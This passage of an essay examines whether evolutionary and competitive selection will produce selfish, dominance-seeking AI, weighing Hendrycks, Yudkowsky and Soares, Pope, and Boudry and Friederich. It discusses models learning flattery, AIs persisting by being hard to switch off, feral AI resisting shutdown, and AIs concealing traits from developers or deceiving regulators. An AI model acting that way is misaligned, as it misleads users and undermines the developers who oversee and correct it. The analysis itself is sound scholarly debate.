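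AI development resembles Darwinian evolution more in some respects than in others. Gradient descent works because small changes to a model's parameters usually cause small changes in its error, and in this smoothness training is much like a clear biological case. In Darwinian evolution, copying is accurate but not perfect, and organisms with complex cells make at most about one lasting error per ten billion DNA letters in each generation. Computer files can be copied with practically no errors, so copying adds almost no variation. For example, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 have identical parameters, though Anthropic offers them to different customers with different safeguards. New variants come from further training or from engineers' decisions. A model's success also depends partly on things outside it, such as its price.

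AI development also differs from natural selection in inheritance, because developers borrow ideas across lineages. Drexler points out that bats will never share the wings that birds evolved. In *K2-Horizon*, three of the six models copy their basic dimensions from Qwen3, a family of models made by the Chinese company Alibaba, and the two largest follow a design from another Chinese developer, DeepSeek. Merging the five specialists goes further, because it passes on skills that each model learned separately, which animals can't do through their genes.

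Boudry and Friederich argue that natural selection "loses traction" when lineages borrow from each other this much. Borrowing alone seems too weak a reason, since they also note that bacteria often exchange genes, and bacteria still evolve by natural selection. A stronger reason is how far intelligent agents direct the process, which Boudry and Friederich consider the most important factor. Engineers direct AI development both when they design new variants and when they choose among the results. Boudry and Friederich think the choosing matters more, because it will lead even random changes towards whatever the people choosing want.

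Spiro (2026), in *Universal statistical signatures of evolution in artificial intelligence architectures*, tried to measure the effect of deliberate direction using 935 published experiments in which researchers removed or altered one part of an AI system. These changes improved performance in 13% of cases, while only 1–6% of mutations were beneficial in the organisms Spiro looked at. Spiro attributes the difference to engineers' foresight and argues that the overall pattern of good and bad changes is otherwise much the same in AI as in biology.

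The 13% is weak evidence of foresight, since researchers usually remove a part to find out what it does, not because they expect an improvement. None of the 140 experiments that Spiro collected by hand showed a benefit, so the beneficial removals all come from experiments that a language model extracted from papers. Spiro also counts 14 design features that several groups invented separately, but accepts that the count overstates their independence because researchers read one another's work.

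Darwinian spaces have no units and no threshold below which a process is too weakly Darwinian to produce animal-like minds. They mainly help show which parts of a comparison with animals are weak. For AI, the weakest part is the assumption that a variant succeeds by looking after itself.

### Having successors without surviving

Drexler traces the importance of survival in animals to their need to stay alive long enough to reproduce. Every living thing belongs to an unbroken chain of DNA copying going back billions of years, so any mental ability that evolved did so in bodies that had to keep themselves alive.

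AI models can have successors without doing anything to protect themselves. According to Drexler, developers select parameters that reduce error, designs that learn efficiently, training procedures that reliably give useful systems, and data that leads to the behaviour they want. He does not list a system's own persistence. The K2 team saved and released 380 checkpoints, which are copies of the models' parameters from different points in training. Anyone can download one and train it further to produce a successor, even if nobody has run it for years.

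It is also often unclear what would count as the individual. *The Resource Frame* describes systems in which dozens of models start up for one task and then stop, and fleet learning, in which many copies of a model work in different places and all receive an update based on what each encountered. Knowledge and skills persist in such a system even if no single copy does.

This is a strong argument against assuming that AI systems inherit a survival drive from the way developers make them. It is weaker as a prediction about behaviour, because training for usefulness can favour persistence in tasks that require it. For example, Anthropic advertises Fable 5.2 as able to work on a problem for days. Drexler accepts that reinforcement learning or imitation of people could lead to self-preserving behaviour, but attributes this to particular design choices, which developers can change, rather than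 to intelligence itself.

### Whether broad ability needed a struggle between AIs

The breadth of today's models comes mostly from pre-training, in which AI systems don't compete with one another. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative compares these models with earlier systems that relied on reinforcement learning. A DeepMind program was better than any human at Go but couldn't play tic-tac-toe. Training a DeepMind system on one Atari game usually made it harder for the system to learn another. Language models became much broader because predicting text about every subject requires some knowledge of every subject.

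The same essay predicted in October 2025 that models would gain less breadth as developers relied more on reinforcement learning. Later results don't clearly support this. Anthropic reports that from Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2, scores rose from 27.6% to 64.9% on a simulated robotics test, from 44.8% to 73.4% on reading charts, and from 32.4% to 49.1% on a coding test. These skills are very different, but Anthropic doesn't explain what caused the gains and may have trained the model for each skill separately. Either way, training on graded tasks can improve a model without making it compete against a rival.

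AIs therefore did not have to struggle against each other to gain broad ability. Experiments have shown that self-play can add to the broad ability of language models, but those models had already learned from human text. People, who evolved, wrote that text, so it remains an open question whether broad ability could have appeared without any evolution.

### What AI borrows from human evolution

The strongest objection is that AI training may have avoided an evolutionary struggle only by using the results of an earlier one. Natural selection produced human brains, and people then spent thousands of years developing and passing on ideas. *How important is language for human-like intelligence?* (2025) argues that anyone who learns a language also learns "a treasure trove of culturally evolved abstractions". A model that learns to predict sentences about debts, causes or prime numbers doesn't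 have to discover for itself that these concepts are useful.

*I Predict Therefore I Am* (2025) argues that language models copy the simplified picture of the world in people's heads, not the world itself. Numbers, for instance, are tools that people invented for reasoning, and a model can learn them from the way people write.

Developers now train models on a great deal of AI-written text, including about 10 trillion tokens in the K2 team's pre-training data. These models still depend on human writing, though less directly, because the models that produced the text had learned from people. The best-known attempts to train AI without human text have produced narrow systems. DeepMind's XLand agents, for instance, showed their skills only inside simulated worlds.

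The objection does show that language models don't prove general intelligence can arise without evolution. They learn from data produced by people, who evolved, so they aren't an independent second case. Nobody knows whether gradient descent could produce a comparably general mind from, say, video of a planet without people. But the objection doesn't show that AI systems have to compete with one another, because a model can use what evolution produced without evolving itself.

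The human abilities behind the training text may have evolved as much through finding food, cooperating and learning from others as through struggles for dominance. A model trained on that text also isn't necessarily limited to human ability. A grader that checks whether a program runs or a proof is valid provides information that nobody had to write down first, and reinforcement learning took game-playing programs well beyond the best human players. Human text also describes human motives, which a model may learn along with human knowledge.

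### Competition between companies

A second objection is that competition between companies produced today's AI. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) lists four major releases in July 2026: Claude Fable 5 on July 1, GPT-5.6 on July 9, Kimi K3 on July 16 and Claude Opus 5 on July 24. Rivalry very probably made developers spend more and move faster. But the release dates don't show how much, and no one can observe what the same researchers would have built with less pressure. *K2-Horizon* came from a university that gives its models away, so people can build a model without planning to sell it. Its team still relied on designs from companies and compared its results with those of competing models.

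Competition can motivate people to build something without being the process that shapes it. Two dairies may compete fiercely to breed cows that give more milk, but a cow gains nothing by fighting the other dairy's cows. The breeders shape the herds by choosing which cows to keep. Similarly, a company may train a model because it fears a rival, but the training rewards the model only for predicting text or completing tasks.

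Competition between companies can affect what a model learns to do, even if the model never competes with another AI system during training, because rivalry influences which tasks companies choose. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* notes that developers and testers judged the July releases mainly on long tasks, economically valuable work and the ability to act as agents, rather than on answering questions. Companies that want to win on such tests have a reason to train for them.

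## How selection shapes goals

Companies choose the tasks they train AI systems on, but the systems don't necessarily acquire the goals the companies intended. Similarly, natural selection favoured people who left many descendants, but few people try to have as many as possible. They want food, sex, status, company and, often, one or two children. These are proxy goals, which accompanied success during selection or training but are not the same as success. Whether competition produces minds that want dominance therefore depends on which proxy goals accompanied winning.

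### From selection pressure to proxy goal

In *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute use squirrels as an example. Many of the squirrels' ancestors starved in winter before they could mate in spring. Those with a slight urge to hide nuts survived a little more often, so the urge spread. A squirrel hides nuts because it has an urge to, and doesn't need to know that winter is coming. Squirrels aren't very good at storing food this way, and a few studies suggest that more than 70% of what they hide is never recovered.

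A squirrel might do better if it hid nuts as part of a plan to have descendants, but it would need a brain that understands winter, food, mating and the links between them. Squirrels' ancestors had to survive winter long before any such brain existed. Similarly, genes that connected the taste of sugar to an existing reward system were enough to make people seek calories, and this took far less than building in a concept of nutrition would have.

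Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, describes these urges as substitutes for natural selection, an idea he takes from the psychologist Donald Campbell. An animal that spits out a bitter berry avoids the poison without having to die of it. The substitutes make mistakes, because some sweet fruit is poisonous too, but selection removes animals whose urges mislead them systematically. This correction takes many generations, and it works only on mistakes that matter in the places where the animals live. If the environment changes faster than that, the urge can outlast its usefulness. With sweet food, this happened in four steps:

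1. People who got more calories left more descendants.
2. Genes that made sweet and fatty food pleasant therefore spread.
3. People invented ways to make such food cheap and plentiful.
4. Eating whatever tastes best now often damages health.

Contraception fits the same pattern. Sex often led to children, so genes that made people want sex spread, and people now use contraception to have sex without children. In *A lot of people want kids*, another supplement to the book, Yudkowsky and Soares point out that sperm banks have to pay their donors, even though donating is an easy way to have more offspring. They also note that births per woman in the most industrialised regions fell from roughly three or four in 1950 to two or fewer in 2023. In the earlier essay *Thou Art Godshatter*, Yudkowsky wrote that people who cared only about fitness would have sex only to reproduce, and would give up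 sweets as soon as sweets reduced their chances of reproducing.

The contraception example is complicated by the fact that people want to have and raise children as well as to have sex. Sex alone was never enough to leave descendants, because human children die without years of care. People also limited their families long before modern contraception, through abstinence, long breastfeeding and sometimes infanticide. A couple who stop at two children may be weighing much the same desires as their ancestors did, but modern contraception has made it much easier to have sex without having children.

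Some critics deny that people have failed by evolution's standard. *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* argues that intelligence enormously increased humans' genetic success, and that if intelligent species often lost interest in reproducing, we should find the ruins of their civilisations. *The evolution argument sucks* (2026) adds that our imperfect drives led to industrial civilisation and the population growth that came with it. The population did grow enormously, but how many descendants people leave is a separate matter from what they want. Parents vaccinate their children because they love them, for example, not to spread their genes. The lack of ruins is also weak evidence, because we know of only one species that developed technology, and one case can't show how often such species stop reproducing.

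Yudkowsky and Soares also imagine a treatment that replaces all the DNA in a child's cells with other molecular machinery and prevents every illness. They expect that most parents would eventually accept it, and infer that people don't care about their genes. *The evolution argument sucks* replies that natural selection doesn't favour a molecule. An animal could easily fill its cells with spare copies of its DNA, but this would not raise its fitness, which depends on having offspring that inherit its traits by whatever means. This reply is correct, so the imagined treatment proves little. Sperm banks are better evidence, because a donor would pass on his traits, yet most men don't donate.

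### When dominance pays

Heylighen writes that natural selection promotes selfishness, and that an organism sees others "in first instance as rivals or competitors". He traces dominance hierarchies and human struggles for wealth and power to this competitive drive. But competition favours a drive for dominance only under certain conditions.

One condition for selection to favour dominance is that animals can keep something worth taking from others. A monkey can guard a small fruit tree by chasing its neighbours away, but it can't guard a forest full of leaves. When food is spread evenly, the animal that eats fastest does best, and threatening others leaves less time to eat.

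The prize also has to be worth the risk of injury. In 1973 John Maynard Smith and George Price introduced a model of this that became known as the hawk-dove game. "Hawks" fight until they win or get hurt, while "doves" back down from anyone who fights. Suppose winning the prize means 2 extra offspring and an injury means 10 fewer. When two hawks meet, each is equally likely to win or be injured, so each averages (2 − 10) / 2 = −4. When a hawk meets a dove, the hawk gets 2 and the dove gets nothing. Two doves average 1 each.

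In a population of doves, a single hawk gets 2 from every meeting while the doves get 1 from one another, so hawks spread. As they do, they meet other hawks more often. When hawks make up 20% of the population, the two strategies do equally well:

hawk: 0.2 × (−4) + 0.8 × 2 = 0.8

dove: 0.2 × 0 + 0.8 × 1 = 0.8

When hawks exceed 20% of the population, they do worse than doves and become rarer. In general, the share of hawks settles at the value of the prize divided by the harm from an injury. If the value of the prize is greater than the harm, hawks take over completely. Something like this happens in some species of fig wasp. The males hatch and mate inside a single fig, so a male that loses a contest may never get another chance to mate. Males of several of these species have huge jaws and fight to the death.

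Rank is useful only if the same animals keep meeting, because every contest between strangers starts afresh. If two hens share a yard, the one that lost yesterday will probably lose again today, so she does better to step aside, and the winner gets the food without a fight. A hierarchy consists of many such settled relationships. Where rank determines who eats and who mates, wanting to rise is a good proxy for leaving offspring. If low-ranking animals can easily live elsewhere, that limits how much the top animals can take from them.

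### When cooperation pays

Selection can also favour animals that give things up for others. In 1964 the biologist W. D. Hamilton worked out when helping a relative spreads the genes behind the help:

rb > c

Here c is the number of offspring the helper gives up, b is the number of extra offspring the relative has as a result, and r is their relatedness. For a rare gene, r is roughly the chance that the relative inherited the same gene from a shared ancestor. For full siblings it is 0.5. Suppose the helper gives up 1 offspring and a full sibling has 3 more as a result. Then rb is 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, which is more than 1, so selection favours the help. For a half-sibling rb is 0.75, and for a first cousin it is 0.375, so selection works against the same help.

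The rule also limits selfishness. If a chick grabs food that is worth 1 offspring to itself but would have been worth 3 to its full sibling, its genes lose 1.5 to gain 1. If the food would have been worth only 1.5 to the sibling, the genes lose 0.75 to gain 1, and selection favours grabbing it.

Close relatives don't always cooperate, because helping one relative may harm another. The biologist Stuart West and colleagues found in 2001 that male fig wasps fought no less in species where the males sharing a fig were more closely related. If all the males in a fig are brothers, sparing one brother mostly takes matings away from another, so the family gains almost nothing. Males fought more where they had fewer chances to mate.

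Kindness towards family is also a proxy goal, since animals don't calculate relatedness. Like the taste for sugar, it can extend to cases where it no longer spreads the helper's genes. Many birds feed whatever chick opens its mouth in their nest, which is usually their own. A cuckoo exploits this by laying an egg there, and the hosts may go on feeding the cuckoo chick when it is several times their size.

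Unrelated animals can gain from reciprocity, which means helping those that help in return. Suppose helping costs 1 and gives the partner 3, and each animal stops helping a partner that cheats. Two animals that help each other each gain 2 per round. A cheat gains 3 in the first round and nothing afterwards. If the chance of another round is one-third, a partnership lasts 1.5 rounds on average, so cooperating is also worth 3. If the chance is higher, cooperating is worth more. The general condition resembles Hamilton's rule, with the chance of meeting again, w, in place of relatedness:

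wb > c

Vampire bats fit this fairly well. A bat can starve after about three nights without blood, and a bat that has fed often regurgitates some for a hungry companion. In captive bats, the amount of food one bat had received from another was a better predictor than relatedness of how much it gave back.

Repeated encounters therefore favour both dominance and reciprocity. Which works better depends partly on whether an animal can take what it wants by force. A strong baboon can seize a piece of fruit, but it can't force another baboon to support it in a fight, so it has to offer something in return. Heylighen's description of organisms as rivals first is too simple, since a gene that leads an animal to feed its sister can outcompete other genes just as well as one that leads it to attack a neighbour.

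### Intelligence and dominance vary separately

The cleverest animals don't have the steepest hierarchies, though we would expect them to if intelligence brought a wish for dominance with it. In a steep hierarchy, high-ranking animals take most of what others want. Macaques offer a good comparison because the species are closely related and have similar brains. Rhesus macaques have steep hierarchies, and low-ranking monkeys seldom fight back. Tonkean macaques have shallow ones, in which low-ranking monkeys often protest and opponents commonly make peace after a fight. Marine Joly and colleagues (2017) gave mental tests to four macaque species and found that all four did about equally well on problems involving objects. The more tolerant species, which have shallower hierarchies, did better at controlling their impulses and at one social task.

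Male chimpanzees form coalitions to gain rank and sometimes kill members of neighbouring groups. Bonobos are similarly intelligent, but females often outrank males, and researchers have seen very little killing. However, a 2024 study found that male bonobos were aggressive towards other males more often than male chimpanzees were, though less often in coalitions.

Dominance doesn't require much intelligence either. Hens have a pecking order, the original example of a dominance hierarchy, and so do the queens of some paper wasp species when they start a nest together. Octopuses are far better at solving problems than wasps, but most live alone, so they have little use for rank.

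Human hierarchies can vary greatly without any change in the brain. Many mobile foragers share meat widely and mock or abandon anyone who tries to give orders, while farming societies have often had kings and slaves. One likely reason is that a stored harvest or an irrigated field is much easier to seize and defend than wild food scattered over a large area. Intelligence affects how an animal pursues rank, as the chimpanzees' coalitions show, but how much rank matters seems to depend more on what the animal can gain from it.

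### What human evolution implies about AI

Yudkowsky and Soares use the history of human desires as evidence about AI. They argue that gradient descent strengthens whatever internal mechanism most easily improves a model's score, and that developers can't tell which one that is. Their main example is flattering users, which often earned models approval in training. The training data fitted both the goal of helping people and the goal of winning their approval, and Yudkowsky and Soares think that models learned something closer to the second. The difference matters most when a model tells users who are losing touch with reality that they are right.

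Yudkowsky and Soares expect the gap to widen as AI becomes more capable. Soares said on the podcast Clearer Thinking that small deviations in a weak system can become large ones in a smarter system, just as a taste for sugar mattered more once people could make Oreos. He and Yudkowsky predict that if AIs care about friendliness only in the way that people care about genetic fitness, the AIs will eventually find a substitute that is to friendliness what birth control is to reproduction.

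This argument doesn't imply that AI will enjoy dominating people. Yudkowsky and Soares expect AI to have goals that would seem pointless to us, and think human extinction would be a side effect of an AI pursuing them. The danger would then come from instrumental convergence, not from the kind of competitive drive Heylighen describes.

The AI researcher Quintin Pope thinks we can learn very little from human evolution about what AI will want. In *Evolution is a bad analogy for AGI* (artificial general intelligence), Pope argues that natural selection shaped people's values only indirectly, by acting on genomes, which specify how a brain learns and which experiences it finds rewarding. Each person's values then form during life. Gradient descent, by contrast, directly adjusts the parameters that produce an AI's behaviour. Pope therefore compares AI training with a person's learning, which suggests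 a closer link between rewards and values than the comparison with evolution does. People who grew up loving dogs, for example, would be unlikely to rid the world of dogs if they became very powerful.

Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, illustrates how much less often natural selection adjusts a mind than learning does. Even if a brain makes only two small adjustments per second, it makes about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation, while natural selection makes one. He also objects to treating the ancestral environment as training and modern life as the use of the trained system, because nobody alive today learned anything in the ancestral environment. Ancient foragers and modern people are more like two systems of the same design, trained separately on different experiences.

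Pope also objects that natural selection could not have produced people who wanted genetic fitness, because nobody in the ancestral environment had the concept, and selection can't favour a trait that doesn't vary. Language models do learn abstract concepts such as human welfare. *Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* argues that training can connect these concepts to a model's behaviour, and gives the example of models that recognise when a distressed user holds an irrational belief and gently point it out.

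Like Boudry and Friederich's work, that essay treats breeding as the better comparison for AI training, and it uses dogs as its example. Dogs have smaller adrenal glands and lower levels of the stress hormone cortisol than wolves, and many breeds hardly ever attack people unprompted. But the essay acknowledges that a superintelligence with a dog's psychology might not behave as well as dogs do, and might replace people with owners it liked better.

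The strength of Pope's main objection depends partly on how much of what people value is learned, which researchers dispute. In *Human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome*, the AI researcher Alex Turner argues that genes can wire up a detector for cute faces, because the nerve cells leading from the eye are in predictable places, but can't do the same for a learned concept, because its location in the brain isn't fixed in advance. Answering a question CuriousApe11 posed in *Natural Selection vs Gradient Descent* (2023), Steven Byrnes, another AI researcher, contrasts this sort of view with that of psychologists such as Steven Pinker, who think learning within a lifetime matters less. Byrnes places Yudkowsky and Soares nearer to Pinker. If they are right, natural selection shaped human values more directly than Pope allows.

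### Answers to the critics

Comparing AI with human learning doesn't remove the problem. Pope grants that people don't always come to want what their brains reward. Most would refuse to press a button that gave them the greatest possible reward but killed someone they loved. This gap between reward and goal is welcome because it leaves people attached to their families. In an AI, whether the gap is welcome depends on which behavior was rewarded. If honest work scored well, a model whose goal became honest work would be better than one whose only goal was a high score, but a model rewarded for flattery may end up with flattery as a goal.

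Pope's point about separate training holds for people born into the modern world, but not for everyone. Women who had grown up without the contraceptive pill began using it within a few years of its arrival in 1960. The pill gave them a new way to act on desires they already had, so they didn't have to grow up again with new ones. An AI system could likewise gain new options after training and use them to pursue a goal it already had.

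Pope argues that if we know what caused something in human evolution, and that cause is absent from AI development, we have no reason to cite evolution in forecasts about AI. In *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz objects that this standard would rule out most arguments from comparable cases. Pope's rule is too strict, because two processes can share a general weakness even if they work differently. But the more they differ, the less we can infer about one from the other, and a genome that builds a learning brain is quite unlike a set of parameters that training adjusts directly.

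Yudkowsky and Soares accept that natural selection and gradient descent differ, but they think the differences make humanlike values less likely. In *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, they argue that natural selection had to fit everything into a genome of about 750 megabytes. With so little room, one simple way to produce people who looked like good friends was to produce people who really were. Gradient descent adjusts billions of parameters, so it can store many separate patterns of friendly conversation without any friendship behind them. *Human Values Are Contingent* makes a similar point about empathy. People can imagine another person's pain by using their own brains, which work in much the same way, but an AI doesn't start with a humanlike brain to use this way.

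This shows how a model might talk kindly without being kind, but not that models do. By the same reasoning, a model might describe ambition without having any, because if friendship depended on peculiar features of human evolution, the love of rank probably did too. Heylighen thinks language models absorb human values from the text they learn from. If that is right, they could absorb the worse values too.

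Developers can also test a model in many more situations than human ancestors ever faced, and retrain it if it behaves badly. This is probably the most important difference between AI training and natural selection. But tests can't easily cover the situation that worries Yudkowsky and Soares most, in which an AI is too powerful for anyone to stop. Developers can't safely give an AI that much power as an experiment, and a simulation might not fool a capable system.

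### What can be inferred

*The evolution argument sucks* accepts that selecting for some criterion can produce a mind whose goals are something other than meeting that criterion. Human evolution is a single example, which is enough to show that this is possible, but not how often it happens, how far the goals will stray or whether developers could correct them.

Evidence from AI systems is more useful for those questions. Models learned flattery as a proxy through gradient descent, which shows, without any analogy to evolution, that training can instil a habit its makers didn't want. In judging how training shapes values, Pope at first gave about 60% of the weight to human learning and about 4% to human evolution, but later shifted much of the weight to results from machine learning.

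The modest conclusion also gives no particular reason to expect dominance as a likely proxy. Animals evolved to seek rank where they repeatedly competed with the same rivals for resources that one animal could keep from the rest. An AI system might learn something similar if its training rewarded it for winning such contests, but predicting text and fixing software don't usually involve them. Selection could also favour dominance after training, if the AI systems that took resources from others were the ones that people, or the systems themselves, copied.

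## Whether competition will select for selfish AI

Dan Hendrycks argued in 2023 that people will end up copying AI systems that benefit at others' expense, even if nobody means to. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. AI systems will differ from one another, new ones will resemble old ones, and some will spread more than others.
2. Competition between companies and between militaries will largely decide which ones spread.
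3. Selection under competition tends to favour selfish traits.
4. The most influential AI systems will therefore tend to be selfish.

Hendrycks's main critics accept that AI systems vary, inherit traits and spread unequally, but they doubt that competing companies and armies will favour selfish systems. A separate dispute, which began in 2026, is about how long people will keep doing the selecting.

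### Hendrycks's argument

Hendrycks expects many different AI systems rather than one, because companies, armies and private users will each adapt models to their own needs. New systems will inherit designs and data from old ones even when developers train them from scratch. He compares this to the history of web browsers. Chrome spread because it had features people wanted, while Internet Explorer became slow and failed to display many websites. Microsoft eventually replaced it with a browser built on the same technology as Chrome.

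Competition also gives people a reason to hand over decisions to AI. Suppose an AI has written a company's advertisements for a year without a serious mistake. Checking its work costs money, so the company stops, and rivals that keep checking have higher costs. Later the company gives the AI access to a bank account and a vaguer task, such as finding new ways to make money. The pressure is stronger in war, where commanders who feel sure of losing without autonomous weapons may accept a 10% chance of losing control of them.

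Selfish traits then spread because they help AIs compete. Suppose one company tells its AI never to break the law, and another tells its AI only not to get caught. The second AI has more options, so it will often earn more. Or suppose one AI is easy to switch off, while a company's daily work depends so heavily on another that removing it would be expensive. The second is more likely to still be running a few years later, although neither wanted to survive.

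Hendrycks uses "selfish" very broadly. An AI that does someone's job more cheaply and leaves that person unemployed counts as selfish, even if it has no concept of a person. So does an AI that becomes popular because lonely people grow attached to it. Hendrycks also accepts that selfish agents don't always hoard power, because doing so can make them less successful. His conclusion therefore covers everything from an addictive app to an attempt to take over the world, and evidence that competition produces addictive apps is not evidence that it will produce AIs that try to take over.

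He also doubts that the mechanisms that lead animals to help one another would lead AI to help people. Under Hamilton's rule, selection favours helping when rb > c, where r is relatedness, b is the recipient's benefit and c is the helper's loss. People and AI aren't related, so r is practically zero and selection doesn't favour an AI that helps people at a loss to itself. Reciprocity requires wb > c, where w is the chance of another round and b is now the benefit to the AI of people's help, so it works only while people can offer enough in return. If w is 0.9, c is 1 and b is 3, then wb is 2.7 and the AI gains by cooperating. If b falls to 0.5, wb is 0.45 and it no longer gains. Hendrycks expects something like this as AI overtakes people, and points out that people rarely cooperate with ravens.

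This reasoning assumes that AI systems no longer need people to multiply. A dog isn't related to its breeder either, but a dog that pleases its breeder is more likely to be bred. As long as people decide which AI systems to copy, people have something very valuable to offer them, because an AI system's fitness is its success at being copied.

The economist Tyler Cowen raised a similar point in Marginal Revolution's *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* (2023). He complained that Hendrycks had reached an extreme conclusion by verbal argument, although biology and economics have many formal models that could have tested it. Cowen wanted a model to account for people copying and recommending AI systems that please them, and he doubted that most people want a ruthless assistant. He also wanted it to include principal-agent contracts, which reward an agent for doing what its employer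 wants. Researchers have since built models of this kind, and *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) includes human control over the copying of AI.

However, Hendrycks had noted that an AI can also spread by only appearing useful, for example by telling users what they want to hear. Cowen's objection gives a reason to think ruthlessness towards customers is less likely, but it does little to rule out flattery, or ruthlessness towards people who aren't customers.

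### The domestication reply

Boudry and Friederich think Hendrycks changes the meaning of "natural selection" partway through his argument. He uses Lewontin's conditions to show that selection acts on AI, but selective breeding also meets those conditions. He then bases the claim that selection favours selfishness mostly on wild animals, whose breeding nobody controls.

Biologists usually call animals domesticated if people control their reproduction. By that standard house cats are only partly domesticated, because most of them choose their own mates. Dogs are a clearer case, because people have often killed those that attacked humans or prevented them from breeding, so in many breeds meeker dogs tended to leave more descendants. Boudry and Friederich think AI systems are in much the same position as dogs. OpenAI decided to build GPT-5; it did not emerge from GPT-4 making slightly altered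 copies of itself that competed in the wild. Boudry and Friederich expect developers to weed out systems that show signs of deceit or of seeking dominance.

They don't claim that domesticated AI must be safe. Some breeders chose fighting dogs for their viciousness, and an army could select AI systems for how well they kill. But the comparison with dogs does establish that selection has no built-in tendency towards selfishness when someone else chooses the parents. The result depends on what the breeders want and what they can detect.

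Hendrycks anticipated part of this reply. He argues that the people nominally in control often have little choice, because a company that selects for safety may lose to one that selects for performance. He therefore regards nearly all industrial AI development as natural selection.

Boudry and Friederich answer with examples in which competition made a technology safer. Passengers care about crashes, so airlines compete partly on safety. The 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie exposed serious failures in the airline's security, and the legal settlements contributed to its bankruptcy. Nuclear power also became safer over the decades, although early critics had predicted that competition would erode its safety standards.

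These examples show that competition doesn't always reward carelessness, but aviation is an unusually favourable case. Passengers have a strong reason to choose safe airlines because they may die in a crash. A company whose AI deceives a regulator or steals from a competitor may profit while someone else bears the harm. This is closer to pollution, which competition encourages unless the law makes polluters pay. Boudry and Friederich include regulation and liability among the conditions for a good outcome, but they admit that AI is harder to regulate than aircraft or reactors because it has so many uses and its developers don't fully understand how it works.

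Unlike a dog, an AI might also understand how people were selecting it and hide whatever they would reject. Boudry and Friederich reply that this argument is circular, since an AI would already have to be selfish to have a reason to hide its selfishness. For natural selection to produce that selfishness, each generation would have to be slightly more selfish than the last, without developers noticing and selecting against it.

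Their reply is effective against the claim that selection would create selfishness from nothing. But a model could acquire an unwanted goal in training, as models learned to flatter, and selecting models by how they appear to behave might then fail to remove it. Boudry and Friederich leave such cases aside because they aren't Darwinian, but acknowledge that the victims of a catastrophe would take little comfort from the distinction.

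Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks about feral AI. They expect that AI systems would evolve a drive to survive and to resist being switched off if they copied themselves without supervision and competed for computing time and money over many generations. They add that very intelligent systems might not stay subject to blind selection for long, because they could plan their own evolution. That seems more likely for a single AI in full control than for many rivals, since markets produce results that no company planned, even though companies plan carefully.

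### Breeding for intelligence

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry published their warning in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) in April 2026. In their terms, domesticated AI evolves in a "breeder" scenario and feral AI in an "ecosystem". Unlike Hendrycks, they don't claim that AI is already evolving in an ecosystem. They also accept, according to Open Forum's *The evolution of AI*, that catastrophe is less likely while people control AI's evolution as a breeder would, but they doubt that people can keep that control.

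One reason is that developers select AI for cognitive ability, whereas farmers selected animals and plants for traits such as fur colour, the taste of milk or the size of an ear of corn, none of which helps an organism escape from a farm. In passages that Boudry quotes, Müller and colleagues argue that people can control other species because people are more intelligent, and that breeding for intelligence closes this gap. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research statement, thousands of years of breeding made animals easier to control, but breeding for intelligence should make AI better at deceiving people.

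Boudry replies with the example of chess programs. Programmers have improved them for decades, and they now play far better than any grandmaster but are no harder to control than they used to be. In his view, a desire for dominance doesn't come automatically with ability. Someone has to program it, or thousands of generations of blind selection have to produce it.

Chess programs show that a system can become superhuman at something without acquiring new desires. But they are a poor test of whether people can control a more general intelligence, because they can do nothing outside chess. They can't write a persuasive email or find a weakness in a computer network, and they have no information about the people who might switch them off. Boudry and Friederich made this point themselves in their earlier paper, where they wrote that a chess program has no conception of what it is or how it was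 trained, and that companies will have strong incentives to build systems that have one.

The comparison with farm animals also has a weakness. Müller and colleagues are right that ability makes escape easier, but it doesn't make a system likely to try. Breeding for intelligence would lead to escapes only if some systems also behaved in ways that took them out of human control, whether because of a goal they had learned or a badly specified task. Intelligence therefore makes other faults more worrying without being a fault itself.

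High intelligence isn't necessary either, according to the HUN-REN statement, which gives the example of the rabies virus, a brainless thing that manipulates the mammals it infects. This is a good reason not to treat human-level AI as the point where danger begins. But rabies evolved this ability in animals that nobody was managing, so it shows what an ecosystem can produce and has little bearing on breeding.

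In July 2026, PNAS published a letter from Boudry and a short answer, *Reply to Boudry*, in which Müller and colleagues gave another reason breeding could go wrong. They expect evaluation of complex AI to be "phenotypic", meaning developers will judge a system by its behaviour because they can't read its inner workings well enough. Rare failures are hard to find this way. If a model does something disastrous once in every million tasks, a developer who tests it on 100,000 tasks has about a 90% chance of seeing nothing wrong. If customers then give the model a billion tasks, they can expect about 1,000 disasters.

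Boudry answers in *What Does AI Want?* that breeders always worked this way, and that they bred dogs for thousands of years without knowing anything about genes. Boudry and Friederich had also noted that potato breeders have sometimes produced poisonous varieties by accidentally reactivating a dormant gene. But a poisonous potato harms the people who eat it, and farmers can stop planting it. Breeding without understanding genes was tolerable because each mistake was small and there was time to correct it. An AI developer can put the same hidden fault into millions of copies within days, and if the fault leads to an irreversible disaster, people won't get a chance to breed it out.

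### Many breeders

Developers may also have less control over which models spread than the domestication argument requires. Some publish their models' parameters, and anyone can then copy and modify the models. Müller and colleagues think this looks "less like husbandry and more like ecology", because users, hobbyists and competitors all influence which versions spread. Even if the original developer selects for docility, an online platform may select for holding people's attention, and criminals may select for skill at attacking computers.

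Boudry answers that domestication never had central control. Medieval crops and dog breeds came from the decisions of thousands of people, many of whom had no breeding plan. He thinks having many breeders could even make AI safer. Dog breeders wanted different things and produced everything from greyhounds to poodles, so AI breeders with different aims are unlikely to converge on a single selfish type.

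He is right that many breeders are still breeders, but whether their variety protects anyone depends on what they have in common. A news site, a game and a companionship app use AI for different purposes, but all three may earn more if people stay longer. Selection could then favour habit-forming AI in all three, just as several breeds of cow can be bred to give more milk. The comparison with dogs also leaves out speed. A careless dog breeder might produce a few litters a year, whereas someone with a dangerous version of a model can publish it for anyone to copy, and nobody can reliably recall the copies.

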